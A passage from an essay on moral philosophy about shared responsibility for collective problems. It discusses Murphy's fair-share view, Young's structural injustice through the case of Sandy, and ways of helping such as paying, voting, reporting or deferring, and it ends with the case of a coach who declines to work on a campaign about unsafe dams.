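The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks that the duty to help others is a shared project, and that nobody has to sacrifice more because others won't do their part. On this view, the eighty households owe £250 each, or £20,000 in total. That is only enough to strengthen two-fifths of the dam, which would be pointless. But Murphy limits how much people must give up without specifying what they spend it on, so the households could put the money towards a warning siren.

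It seems unfair that a household should pay £375 extra because its neighbours refuse to contribute. But if two children are drowning in Singer's pond and one of the two passers-by walks off, few people would say the other may stop after saving one child. She can justly complain about the man who left, but the second child isn't to blame for his leaving. Nor are the villagers' children to blame if adults refuse to pay for the dam. A fair share is a reasonable limit when the extra cost is high or the extra benefit small, but £375 is not much to pay to keep a dam from bursting above one's house.

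Heroic responsibility goes to the other extreme, since one household would have to pay the whole £50,000 if the other 199 refused. Few households could afford that, but one that couldn't might still persuade some of the others to contribute, which would probably do more good than ruining itself.

### Sandy's flat

Iris Marion Young's main example of structural injustice is Sandy, a single mother with two children, who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. When she finds a flat, the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. She may become homeless, though nobody she has dealt with has broken a law or treated her badly.

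Young argued that everyone whose ordinary activities help produce such results shares a responsibility to change them. This includes people who buy, let, build and plan housing, and even Sandy. They can meet this responsibility only by acting together. To decide what to do, they should consider how much influence they have, how much they gain from current arrangements, how strong their interest in change is, and whether they already belong to a group that could act. A landlord who sits on a planning committee has influence and benefits from high rents. Sandy has little influence but a strong interest in change, and she knows things about looking for a flat that the committee may not.

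Young thought that we can criticise people who fail to act on their responsibility but shouldn't blame them, partly because blame makes people defensive. Martha Nussbaum objected that people could then go on doing nothing forever without being to blame. If a woman ought to do something about housing this year and does nothing, next year she is to blame for having done nothing. This seems right, provided she had a reasonable chance to know that she should act and to do so.

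Young's account suits unsolved problems because a tenants' group can look for a solution together. Michael Doan thinks groups usually do this. But the account applies only to harm that people's own activities help produce. Someone who could help stop a new disease but has done nothing to spread it would need a different reason to join in.

### Paying, voting, reporting and deferring

None of these views requires most people to work on a problem themselves. People can often do their part in other ways, but each of those ways requires some knowledge and can fail.

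| What a person does | What they need to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for the work | Who does it well and could use more money | The work needs skilled people or permission more than money |
| Votes | What the candidates propose, and whether the office has the power to do it | No candidate proposes anything useful |
| Reports what they have seen | What they saw, how sure they are, and who can act on it | The person they tell does nothing |
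| Defers to someone better placed | That this person is competent, has accepted the job and is doing it | Everyone assumes that somebody else is in charge |

A donor can know less about a problem than the people she funds, but she has to know something about those people. If she can't judge their work herself, she can look for an independent organization that evaluates it. A voter needs less detail, but she has to weigh the problem against everything else the candidates propose, since a candidate who promises to inspect dams may also plan to close a hospital.

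Reporting may require the least knowledge. Morel's figures would have been worth passing on even if he had never worked out what they meant. But a report is useful only if it reaches someone with the power and the will to act. Jones had a motive to believe the king, because the Congo contract was very profitable. A person who reports a danger should therefore find out whether anyone acted on the report. If no one did, she is in the same position as the data scientist whose manager would not let her test the drug.

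People defer to others more often than they do any of these things, usually without thinking about it. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who created the American nuclear navy, used to say that people can delegate a responsibility but still have it. This is true of his officers and of the landlord with a managing agent. A villager has no such role, but she hasn't deferred to anyone if she only assumes that some engineer is looking after the dam.

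### Someone who looks and says no

Suppose a woman who coaches a children's swimming team spends three evenings reading about old dams in her county and concludes that several are dangerous. A campaign to have them inspected needs a secretary. She would be good at the job, but it would take up her Saturdays and she would have to stop coaching, so after thinking it over she says no.

She has arguably taken responsibility. She didn't avoid the facts, and she could explain her decision honestly to anyone living below a dam. She can't accept every job that needs doing, and the children already depend on her. If everyone who looked into a problem were expected to work on it, busy people would have a good reason never to look, like the small charity that was better off not testing the school for lead.

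The case against her is that reading about the dams has not made them any safer. Taking responsibility for a problem ordinarily means answering for what becomes of it, and she has declined to do that. Unlike her neighbour, she can no longer plead ignorance, and if everyone judged as she did, nobody would serve as the campaign's secretary. People are also good at finding reasons for what suits them. Jones looked into the Congo too, decided that the king's reforms were on their way, and kept using his ships to carry rifles there and rubber back.

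The coach's critics are right that she hasn't taken responsibility for the dams, though she has taken responsibility for her decision, as her defenders say. Whether she should have taken responsibility for the dams depends on what she owed the people below them. Jones could not fulfil his duty by making inquiries, because his firm was helping to do the harm and he could have stopped carrying the cargo. The coach has harmed nobody and has no role that makes her responsible for the dams, so she may weigh them against her other commitments. But she could not do the same with every problem forever. If she read carefully about the dams, then hunger, then epidemics, and always found a good reason to do nothing, she would in practice be following the principle of never helping, which Kant ruled out.

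Even if she is right to decline, she still has reason to help in ways that take little effort. She can tell the campaign promptly, so it can ask somebody else, and pass on her notes. If she hears in the spring that nobody has taken the job, she should think again, because she declined when she could still expect someone else to take it.
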